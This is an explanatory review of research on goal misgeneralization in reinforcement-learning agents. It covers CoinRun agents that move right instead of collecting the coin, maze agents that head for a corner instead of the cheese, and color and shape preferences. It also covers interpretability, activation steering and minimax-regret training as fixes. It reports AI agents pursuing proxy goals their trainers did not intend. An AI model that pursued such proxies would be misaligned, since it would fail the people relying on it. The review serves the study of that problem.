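The black backgrounds also allowed a more direct test. An agent that chooses a green line over a red one is presumably using the green channel, where the red line is invisible, so it should also choose the yellow gem over the red line. The agents split roughly evenly between the red and green lines, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between the lines did predict its choice between the gem and the red line, but it accounted for 56% of the variation between agents ($R^2 = 0.56$), less than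 Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have responded to shape as well.

Another result doesn't fit the explanation well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible only in the red channel, and then gave them a choice between a yellow line and a red gem. In the red channel, these objects differ only in shape, so the agents should have chosen the line. Instead, they split about evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain it. The green channel, where the yellow line also appears, may be part of the reason. In their plots, the same agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps treating them as walls. So the red channel probably explains much of the agents' behavior, but what they learn about the other channels seems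 to matter too.

They also looked for rare behavior by training 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and giving each agent 11 different choices. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying fully competent. The figure of "1 in 500" for such outliers is not a reliable estimate of how common they are, because it rests on single agents found by searching thousands of measurements. But each choice was tested on 1,000 levels, so a strong preference like this one is not just noise in the test.

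### Twenty-four objects instead of two

A May 2026 study compares many more colors and shapes. Its mazes are 8 by 8 grids in which each cell has a 20% chance of being a wall. The goal in training is one of 12 objects, which combine three colors (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Some of the 298 agents trained on a single goal. Others trained in two stages, keeping their network weights when the goal changed to a different object. Some training mazes also contained a distractor, a second object that was not the goal.

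The tests add the color green and two more shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which makes 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent faced every pair. The team then summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that chess players use for rankings. Each object gets a score $V$, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

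If A leads B by 400 points, the agent picks A about ten times as often as B. An agent may also reach neither object, so "no goal" counts as a competitor with a score of zero.

A single ranking can't describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To test the scores, the team calculated them from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. Excluding near-ties, 89.73% of the predictions were correct, so most of these agents' choices are consistent enough to be described by a single ranking.

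On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than color did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of other colors to red objects of other shapes. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Agents trained on black objects, which are the same color as the walls, chose mostly by shape.

When agents were trained in two stages, their preferences from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and the new feature was harder to learn. An agent that already preferred red things learned much less about crosses from training on a red cross than an untrained agent did.

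### Latent policy gradients

The team also tried to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training alone, without looking at the agent. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the 4.8 million weights of the real network with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. It works like this:

1. Each object is a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for each color and shape. An entry is 1 if the object has the feature and 0 if it doesn't.
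2. The simulated agent has ten adjustable numbers $w$, and the value it places on an object is $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. $S$ is a table of numbers, the same for all agents, that determines how quickly each feature gains value and which features the agents mix up.
3. The probability that the simulated agent goes for the goal rather than for nothing is $p=e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$.
4. Training adjusts $w$ in small steps to increase the objective
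$$J=p+\tau\,h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$
5. If there is a second stage, the simulation continues with the new goal from the $w$ that the first stage produced.
6. In a test with objects $a$ and $b$, the probabilities of reaching $a$, $b$ and neither are in the ratio $e^{v_a}:e^{v_b}:1$.

The first part of $J$ is the chance of getting the reward. If it were the only part, $v$ would grow forever. The second part, $h(p)$, is an entropy term like PPO's entropy bonus, and it is largest when $p$ is one half. The derivative shows where the two balance:

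$$\nabla_w J=(1-\tau v)\,p(1-p)\,S^{T}\phi$$

Learning stops when $v=1/\tau$. The team fitted $\tau$ at 0.698, so $v$ stops at about 1.43, where the simulated agent has an 81% probability of going for its goal.

The formula also explains how training on one object changes the value of others. Each step moves $w$ in the direction $S^{T}\phi$, so another object gains more value the more it resembles the goal, as measured by the table $SS^{T}$. The diagonal of this table gives the fitted strength of each of the seven features that appeared in training goals.

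| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.88 |
| Ring | 6.14 |
| Plus | 6.12 |
| Blue | 4.84 |
| Red | 4.52 |
| Diamond | 3.50 |
| Black | 1.59 |

For a simulated agent trained on a red cross and choosing between a blue cross and a red diamond, the fitted formulas give 56% for the blue cross, 12% for the red diamond and 32% for neither. For one trained on a red diamond and choosing between a red cross and a blue diamond, they give 35% for the red cross and 29% for the blue diamond. The method therefore reproduces the reversal between the two real agents, though the real agent trained on the red diamond had a stronger preference for red.

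The effects of a first stage follow from the same formula. An agent that already values red starts a second stage on a red cross with $v$ closer to $1/\tau$, so less learning remains and the cross shape gains less value. This resembles blocking in animal conditioning. If the new goal has nothing in common with the old one, little pushes the old values down, so they persist.

### How good are the predictions?

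The team fitted 57 numbers (55 in $S$, plus $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$) to the choices of all 298 agents. They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| All three outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |
| Simulating only the last stage | 0.204 |
| Simulating both stages at once, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
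| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Best possible fit of feature values to each agent's own choices | 0.125 |
| Best possible fit of a separate value for each object and agent | 0.092 |

The error was almost the same, 0.153, for training histories that the team had left out of the fitting. The method also worked when they fitted it only to agents with one stage and applied it to agents with two, with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities. It predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.71% of cases that were not near-ties, close to the 89.73% for the Elo scores, even though those scores come from watching the agent in question. Its accuracy is lower, 79.03%, when the team counts only episodes that end at one of the objects, which also changes which pairs count as near-ties.

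Ignoring the order of the stages made the predictions only slightly worse, while ignoring the first stage made them much worse. The evidence that early preferences persist is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the order of the goals matters.

The method assumes that the value of a red cross is the value of red plus the value of a cross, but a real agent might value the combination and neither part. This assumption increases the error. In the last two rows of the table, even the best additive values leave an error of 0.125, compared with 0.092 when every object has its own value. A version with combinations of features did worse than the main method, but it could not represent agents mixing up different features. It did better than an additive version under the same restriction (0.161 against 0.177), so combinations probably matter somewhat.

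Another weakness is that the team trained only one agent for each training history. They argue that having many similar histories largely makes up for the lack of repeated runs. This is reasonable for averages, such as the average strength of crosses across all agents trained on a cross. It is less convincing for the comparison between the red cross and the red diamond, which involves just two agents, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed alone can reverse a preference. The study also covers only one network, one training algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two stages.

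### Color in 2022, shape in 2026

The 2022 agents chose objects by color, while the 2026 agents mostly chose them by shape, although both groups were trained with PPO to find objects in mazes. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

The most obvious difference between the 2022 and 2026 mazes is the image. In the 2022 mazes, the objects that were visible often covered only a few pixels, so their shapes were hard to make out. In the 2026 mazes, each cell is 16 by 16 pixels in a 128-by-128 image, and a cross looks clearly different from a ring. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek made both shapes clearly visible and most of their agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

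The studies also used different colors. Yellow shares one channel with red and another with green, so an agent trained on yellow can treat red or green as yellow or ignore it. The red, green and blue in the 2026 study each use a single channel, so they don't overlap. Black was a poor guide to the goal because the walls were also black, and including it made color look weaker on average.

The studies also used different networks. Langosco and colleagues used IMPALA, while the 2026 team used Nature-CNN, which has fewer layers. Nobody has trained both networks on the same objects, so how much this difference contributes is unknown. Earlier research gives no clear basis for expecting agents to favor color or shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite an argument that color should be easier because an agent observes it directly but has to learn shape, while the 2026 team cites findings that convolutional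 networks tend to classify images by shape.

Training length seems a less likely explanation for the color result. The 2022 agents trained for 200 million steps and those of Ramanauskas and Şimşek for 10 million, in much smaller mazes, yet both sets of agents mostly chose the yellow gem over the red line. The 2026 team suggests that much longer training might make the strongest features and the earliest preferences less important, but did not test this.

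Replacing the red line with a green one changed the choice of many agents, and replacing a cross with a diamond made red the stronger feature. The gem and line results therefore don't establish that such networks prefer color, nor does the 2026 average establish that they prefer shape. Color and shape are probably too broad as categories. The 2026 strengths are more useful because they give a separate number for each feature, though they may hold only for that network and those images. Training IMPALA agents on the 2026 objects, with several seeds for each goal, would show whether the ranking holds for a different network.

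## Tests of what the trained networks respond to

When the coin has been moved, an agent that always moves right and one that heads for the tall wall at the end of the level both stop at that wall with the same score. Scores therefore can't distinguish them, and watching them play doesn't help much. To separate such proxies, researchers examined the critic's predictions, built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through, and looked inside the networks.

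### The critic's predictions without a coin

Langosco and colleagues started with the critic of their CoinRun agent, which shares its convolutional layers with the actor but has its own layers on top. They compared the critic's average predictions for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view.

The critic's value predictions were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic misgeneralizes too, by assigning a high value to the end of the level instead of the coin.

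A high prediction at the end of a level with no coin there is clearly wrong, because there is no reward to collect. The weak response to coins elsewhere is harder to judge. A critic learns to predict the reward its actor will earn, and this actor runs past many coins. Even a perfect critic would predict no reward from a coin the actor will miss. The averages could also hide a small effect, or one that occurs only in certain places.

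Langosco and colleagues also made *attribution maps*, which show how strongly the critic's prediction would respond to a small change in each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They are cautious about these maps because the direction of the effect is often hard to understand. For example, buzzsaws, which kill the character, sometimes seemed to raise the prediction. Langosco and colleagues therefore looked only at the size of each effect, and they acknowledge that the coin might still be somewhat important. Because the maps measure only small changes, they also can't show what would happen if the whole wall or coin disappeared.

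### A wall that the agent can walk through

Langosco and colleagues tested the actor differently, using levels they built with an end wall the agent could pass through. They reasoned that an actor consistent with the critic would stop at the wall, or come back to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. In the episode they plot, the critic's prediction was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually is in training.

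"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" concludes that the actor follows a "move right" proxy and the critic a "move to the wall" proxy. It calls what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

PPO's use of the critic makes this plausible. With the settings in this experiment, PPO scores an action largely by how the critic's prediction changes soon afterwards. A change 13 steps later counts about half as much as an immediate one. On ordinary levels, moving right brings the agent closer to the coin, which usually raises the prediction, so PPO makes moving right more probable. The actor can therefore learn to move right without learning anything about the wall. After training, nothing makes the actor choose the actions that lead to the highest prediction.

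The agent passed through the wall in all 114 trials, so chance is unlikely to explain the result, but the interpretation is less certain. An agent following either proxy would move right until it reached the wall. Once through, it sees images unlike any from training, with the end wall behind it. Successful training episodes ended at the wall, so the agent never had to practice standing still there or going back. An agent that had learned to head for the wall might therefore fail this test because it didn't know how to stay there. The unfamiliar images could also explain why the critic's predictions are lower beyond the wall.

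"Move right" is still the better description of the actor, because it correctly predicts what happened all 114 times. The test also shows that the critic's predictions don't reliably indicate where the actor will go. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic predicted rewards correctly.

### The coin feature in OpenAI's agent

Before anyone had moved the coin, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied a different CoinRun agent in more detail in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They trained a network with five convolutional layers on the original game for about 2 billion steps, after which it failed on only about 1 in 200 levels. They wanted to know which objects the network detects and how these affect the critic's prediction.

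They worked mainly with the third convolutional layer, whose output consists of 32 channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, that roughly corresponds to positions in the image. If $a$ stands for all of these activations and $F(a)$ for the critic's prediction, the attribution is

$$a\odot\int_0^1\nabla F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The method increases the activations gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each one changes the prediction along the way. The results sum to exactly $F(a)-F(0)$, which is not true of a map based only on small changes to the pixels.

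Hilton and colleagues then combined the channels into a few features and looked at the parts of game images that activated each feature most. Some features responded to coins, others to buzzsaws, enemies moving left, or long walls. Coins usually raised the critic's prediction and enemies lowered it. Once, the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin, and the prediction rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. (The critic's output is roughly the agent's chance of finishing the level, slightly reduced for delay.)

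To check that the features mattered, they edited the network's weights so that later layers ignored one of them. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed the agent:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
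| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits mostly worked as intended. Enemies can turn around, which may explain the increase in the last column. The agent with the buzzsaw edit still did much better than the original agent did when buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have another way of detecting buzzsaws. Hilton and colleagues did not report a similar edit for coins.

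### Do the two coin results agree?

Hilton and colleagues found that coins usually raised the critic's prediction, while Langosco and colleagues found no significant effect. The two groups studied different networks and slightly different versions of the game, and Hilton's agent trained for ten times as many steps. But the results may not conflict even if the networks are similar.

One reason is that attribution divides a prediction among features that always occur together. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues explain that if the prediction should rise by 2 points there, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would work about equally well in training but give very different predictions for a coin without a wall. Hilton and colleagues raised this to explain why attributions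 sometimes have an unexpected sign, and did not discuss what it might mean for the agent's goal.

A coin's effect may also be small and depend on its surroundings. The false coin that raised the prediction by 3 points was next to a wall, as real coins are in training. An effect of that size would be easy to miss in an average over many different images.

The feature for coins also responded to the painted square in the corner of the image when the character was moving right at full speed. Because CoinRun centers the image on the character, coins never appeared in the left half of the images, so the network was never trained on images of a coin that the character had already passed.

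The same OpenAI agent ignored the coin when other researchers moved it. A network can therefore have a feature that detects coins, and a critic whose prediction rises when a coin is visible, even if its actor does not pursue coins.

### More levels, clearer features

The features were this easy to recognize only in agents trained on many levels. Hilton and colleagues propose the *diversity hypothesis* that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training levels vary enough in the relevant respect. CoinRun varies the positions of objects but uses only a small set of images, and the features they could interpret were mostly about objects.

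To test the hypothesis, they varied the number of training levels and trained two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged how interpretable eight features of each network were. The table shows averages over both networks and both researchers.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
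| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

In a network trained on 100 levels, the critic's prediction rose smoothly during an episode, as if the network had memorized how many steps were left, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. The ratings are rough. The four for 100 levels ranged from 3.75% to 52.5%, and the researchers could partly guess how many levels a network had trained on. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

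Even if the hypothesis is right, an agent with an interpretable coin feature won't necessarily pursue coins. Training on varied levels encouraged the network to detect coins and walls wherever they appeared on the screen. But the coin and the wall always appeared together, so nothing in training encouraged the network to treat a coin without a wall differently from a wall without a coin.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

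The maze agents' behavior did not show whether they fail to see cheese far from the corner or see it and go to the corner anyway. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internal workings of an agent from the region series that had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 cells.

This agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the 5,239 mazes that Mini and colleagues considered. Each maze had the cheese outside the training region and contained a *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner separate. The agent is a milder case of goal misgeneralization than the agents trained with regions of size 1 and 2, which did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 cells.

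About halfway through, the network represents the image as 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels while moving the cheese and found eleven with positive activations at the cheese's position. To test whether these channels carry only the cheese's location, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If they do, the replacement should affect the network's behavior only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze.

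Across 200 mazes, the agent's most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The changes that occurred with the cheese in the same place suggest that the channels also carry information other than its location.

A second measurement gives weaker support. It averages the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

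| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Replacing the cheese-tracking channels had 70% as much effect when the cheese was in the same place as when it was in a random one. According to the team's earlier forum post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), project supervisor Alex Turner found this a bit weaker than he expected. An average over every square may understate the effect, though, because on many squares the agent would make the same move wherever the cheese was.

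These results make it unlikely that at least this agent simply fails to detect the cheese. When the cheese-tracking activations came from a maze with cheese far from the training region, the agent in the paper's example ignored that location, just as it often ignored real cheese there. The cheese's location was represented halfway through the network, but later layers made less use of it. This may be because the network is sensitive to position and the cheese appeared only near the top right in training.

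### Steering the mouse

Mini and colleagues then tried to send the agent to places they chose. They set a single activation in one of the eleven channels to a high value, and the agent often went toward the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less reliably for places far from the route to the top right corner.

They measured success as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the direct path to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 cells, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they changed one activation and 0.695 when they changed one in each of the eleven channels. With a probability of 0.647 at every step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without deviating only about 1.3% of the time, although it might still arrive after some detours. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking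 cheese.

Mini and colleagues also ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get what they call the *cheese vector*. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector from the activations during play made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese, while adding it had no effect. According to the forum post, random changes of similar size instead made the agent's behavior somewhat incoherent.

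Subtracting a cheese vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two cells of its position in the original maze. Subtraction therefore seems to hide cheese at one location rather than reduce a general interest in cheese. This would explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the agent could already see the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent toward that corner, but subtracting it did not drive the agent away.

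### Several goals, or one trade-off

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. They used three distances to predict whether it would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, and the straight-line and path distances from the decision square to the cheese. Their predictions were correct 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would reach the cheese.

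The distance from the cheese to the corner contributed most to the accuracy, which fell to 75.9% without it. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, yet the paper relies on this distance for its most surprising claim, that cheese attracts the agent more when it is close in a straight line, regardless of how long the path is. The straight-line and path distances from the decision square are strongly correlated, so their effects are hard to separate. Among thirteen agents trained with different regions, a shorter straight-line distance made reaching the cheese more likely in nine, had no effect in three and made it less likely in one. The appendix is appropriately more cautious about this claim than the main text.

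Predictable choices also don't require several goals. An agent that always weighed the cheese against the corner, and gave distant cheese less weight, would make much the same choices. In some mazes, though, the agent went to neither. According to the forum post, the team at first dismissed these cases as exceptions, but later decided that the agent's goals were richer than cheese and corner.

A later study of Procgen's Heist suggests that dedicated channels halfway through the network, like the eleven for cheese, may not be typical of agents with more than one target. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order. In the first layer, some channels specialized in one object, such as the blue key, but in the later convolutional layers the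 same channels responded to all the keys, at different strengths. In a maze without locks, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key 94% of the time instead.

The thesis summary warns that such a large change puts the network in a state that doesn't occur in normal play. The agent may then choose the green key for a different reason than it normally would. The same caution applies to the maze edits, because Mini and colleagues also adjusted the size of their changes until the agent responded.

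## Training on levels that tell the goals apart

Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, but Langosco and colleagues already knew to vary the coin's position. Someone training an agent for a new task usually doesn't know which proxy goals it might learn. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues asked whether the training method could automatically find levels that tell the goals apart. They took their methods from mainstream reinforcement learning, where researchers use them to speed up learning and make agents more capable on unfamiliar levels.

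### Two kinds of levels

Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected *return* of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, meaning the total reward it earns under the intended goal, with later rewards counting for less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then sort levels by what happens to policies that pursue the proxy goal perfectly:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.
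- A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under the intended goal.

If pursuing the proxy costs something, but never more than $C$, the level belongs to neither group.

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. An agent is never penalized for heading to the corner in such a maze, however often it plays. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing, but some corner-seeking agents still lose very little reward there, since they could visit the corner first and then go back for the cheese.

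The share of training levels that distinguish the goals is $\alpha$, and the share of such levels among those the agent plays after training is $\beta$. Goal misgeneralization is most likely when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and does the most damage when $\beta$ is close to 1. In the original CoinRun experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.

### What it costs to ignore the cheese

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01, every return lies between 0 and 1, and an agent that always finds the cheese earns 1 on every maze. An agent that always goes to the corner and stays there earns 1 on the 99% of training mazes where the cheese is in the corner and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.99. Ignoring the cheese lowers its average training return by only 0.01, but it can lose the entire reward on a maze where the cheese is somewhere else.

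Ordinary training aims at the highest average return and never quite gets there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by assuming that training ends with some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Write $V_{\text{train}}$ and $V_{\text{new}}$ for average returns on the training levels and the new levels, with a star for the best achievable value. Their first theorem is that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy goal on the new levels and for which

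$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi)\ \ge\ V^*_{\text{train}}-\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{new}}(\pi)\ <\ V^*_{\text{new}}-\beta C$$

The proof generalizes the cheese example. The policy pursues the proxy perfectly, so it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels. It loses at most 1 on distinguishing levels, which make up a share $\alpha$ of training, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$. It loses more than $C$ on each distinguishing level among the new levels.

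This shows only that a misgeneralizing policy can qualify as nearly optimal. Many other policies also qualify, including ones that go for the cheese. The theorem doesn't predict which one PPO will find, because that depends on what the network learns most easily.

### Minimizing the largest regret

*Regret* is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return that the policy gets:

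$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

The corner-seeking agent has a regret of 0 on almost all of its training mazes and near 1 on the rare distinguishing ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an *adversary*, a second program that chooses levels to maximize the agent's regret. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep giving it mazes where its regret is high. The agent's objective, called *minimax expected regret*, is to minimize its largest regret.

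Their second theorem concerns policies that come within $\varepsilon$ of this objective. Let $\Lambda$ be any mixture of levels, and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ the average regret on it. Then

$$\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda)\le\min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V_{\text{new}}(\pi)\ge V^*_{\text{new}}-\varepsilon$$

This follows because an agent that sees the whole level could in principle play every level optimally, so the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum therefore has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture of levels, including the new one.

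In the cheese example, a corner-seeking policy has a maximum regret near 1, so it can't meet this condition for any small $\varepsilon$, no matter how rare the distinguishing mazes are in training.

The proof doesn't use the proxy goal, so the guarantee covers all proxies, even ones that nobody has thought of. But the condition is demanding, because a policy that meets it is already nearly optimal on every level in the space. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy that is nearly optimal on every mixture must meet the condition. The main difficulty is getting a real training method close to meeting it.

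The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see the whole level, as in CoinRun, where the image shows only the area around the character. If the coin might be in either of two places out of view, no policy can be optimal for both, so some regret is unavoidable. Training for minimax regret then doesn't reward the agent for reducing its regret on other levels below that unavoidable amount.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training on the levels where the agent scores lowest, but the resulting agents played poorly even on ordinary levels. A maze in which walls seal off the cheese gives every agent a score of 0, so an adversary that selects for low scores favors such mazes. In the corner game, they made up about 18% of the ordinary training mazes but about 80% of the ones this adversary kept, for most values of $\alpha$. Selecting for high regret avoids the problem because no agent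 could have done better on an impossible maze, so its regret is 0.

### Three ways of choosing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared one ordinary training method with two that approximate the adversary. All three use PPO and the same kind of network.

*Domain randomization* is the ordinary method. In each round of PPO, the agent trains on a newly generated batch of levels. On average, a share $\alpha$ of these are distinguishing levels. The agent almost never sees the same level twice.

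*Prioritized level replay*, in a version called PLR⊥, keeps a store of 4,096 levels and alternates between two kinds of rounds:

1. In about two rounds out of three, the generator makes new levels. The agent plays them without learning, and the program estimates its regret on each. Levels with high regret go into the store and push out those with low regret.
2. In the other rounds, the agent plays levels from the store and learns from them. The program then updates their regret estimates.

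If the agent ignores the cheese, distinguishing mazes gradually fill the store. But PLR⊥ has to wait for the generator to produce them.

*ACCEL* (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) adds a third step. After each learning round, it copies the levels the agent has just played, makes twelve random edits to each copy, and estimates the regret on the edited levels as well. An edit might add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, no edit could turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL could make many variants of a distinguishing level only after it had found one.

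Both methods require the best possible return on a level, which is normally unknown. The *max-latest* estimator takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level and subtracts the agent's latest average return. The *oracle-latest* estimator calculates the true maximum with a program that solves the level. In a maze where the cheese is 10 steps away, for instance, the maximum is $0.999^{9}$, or about 0.99.

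The first estimator misses regret in mazes where the agent has never reached the cheese. The agent's best and latest returns in such a maze are both 0, so its estimated regret is also 0, although its true regret is 0.99. The estimate can rise above 0 only after the agent has happened to reach the cheese at least once. The oracle avoids this problem, but it works only in games simple enough to solve exactly.

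### Cheese, dishes and chests

The three test games resemble the altered Procgen games but are simpler. Each takes place in a 13-by-13 maze where every cell has a 25% chance of being a wall, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. The agent sees the whole maze as a set of grids of zeros and ones, one for each kind of object, so objects can't vanish as they did in the shrunken images of the color and shape experiment.

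- In *Cheese in the Corner*, the proxy is the top left corner.
- In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is the dish. Touching either one ends the episode. The dish appears in six identical grids and the cheese in only one, which makes the dish easier to learn.
- In *Keys and Chests*, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

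Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10% and also ran 0% and 100%. They trained agents for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, and tested them on 256 distinguishing levels. To rule out capability failures, they checked that the agents still did well on ordinary levels and that low scores on distinguishing levels coincided with success at the proxy goal. In Keys and Chests, where a proxy goal is hard to define, they instead used the number of keys the agent was carrying.

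### How rare is too rare?

| Game | Domain randomization stops failing at | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | All hold at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | Hold at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | Hold at lower shares with the oracle; ACCEL with max-latest does worse than domain randomization |

The best combination was ACCEL with the oracle, which was robust in all three games at every positive share tested. By a rough calculation, the generator produces about 1.6 million mazes in 200 million training steps. At a share of 0.001%, only about 16 of those are distinguishing, so ACCEL must have succeeded by making variants of very few examples. Among the regret-based methods, PLR⊥ with max-latest was generally the least robust.

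In Keys and Chests, max-latest failed to raise the share of distinguishing levels above what the generator supplied. When chests are scarce, an agent seldom earns a high return by chance, so the program underestimates the possible return and discards the levels the agent most needs. ACCEL's edits seem to have made this worse by filling the store with variants of the wrong levels. This is probably the paper's most important negative result, because the oracle isn't available for most realistic tasks.

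The regret-based methods took about twice as long to train because they play many levels only to estimate regret. To check whether more training would close the gap, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained an agent with domain randomization for 1.5 billion steps in Cheese on a Dish. The agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing when 0.1% of the training levels told the goals apart. With smaller shares of these levels, it still did worse than most of the regret-based methods had done after 200 million steps.

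These thresholds depend on the game. With the dish in one grid instead of six, even domain randomization was fairly robust when only a small share of levels distinguished the goals, but adding grids made it much more vulnerable. So 0.1% of distinguishing levels may be enough or far too little, depending on how much easier the proxy is to learn than the intended goal.

This also makes the comparison with CoinRun difficult. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that a 2% share "prevents" goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, which slightly overstates the effect, because the failure rate kept falling at larger shares. Still, 2% had a large effect in CoinRun, while the corner maze needed about 10%. The games, networks and measurements all differ, and none of the experiments isolates the reason.

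Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran an experiment resembling the region series in the original corner maze. In the rare distinguishing mazes used for training, they kept the cheese within a square next to the corner, then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization failed for every size of square. The regret-based methods picked out the distinguishing mazes and in some cases produced agents that found cheese all over the maze. But when the team tested individual agents trained with these methods on 122 cheese positions in one maze, some reliably failed to collect the cheese in certain positions.

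### Correct rewards on rare levels

The minimax method doesn't require anyone to know the proxy goal in advance, but it does make two other demands.

First, distinguishing levels must be available in training. If $\alpha$ is 0 and no edit can create a distinguishing level, even the best adversary cannot supply one. In a variant of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere, agents learned the intended goal with $\alpha$ at 0. This is encouraging because the designer only has to let the cheese move, without suspecting beforehand that agents might learn to seek the corner. But she still has to build a generator that allows this movement, and the ordinary CoinRun generator fixes the coin's position.

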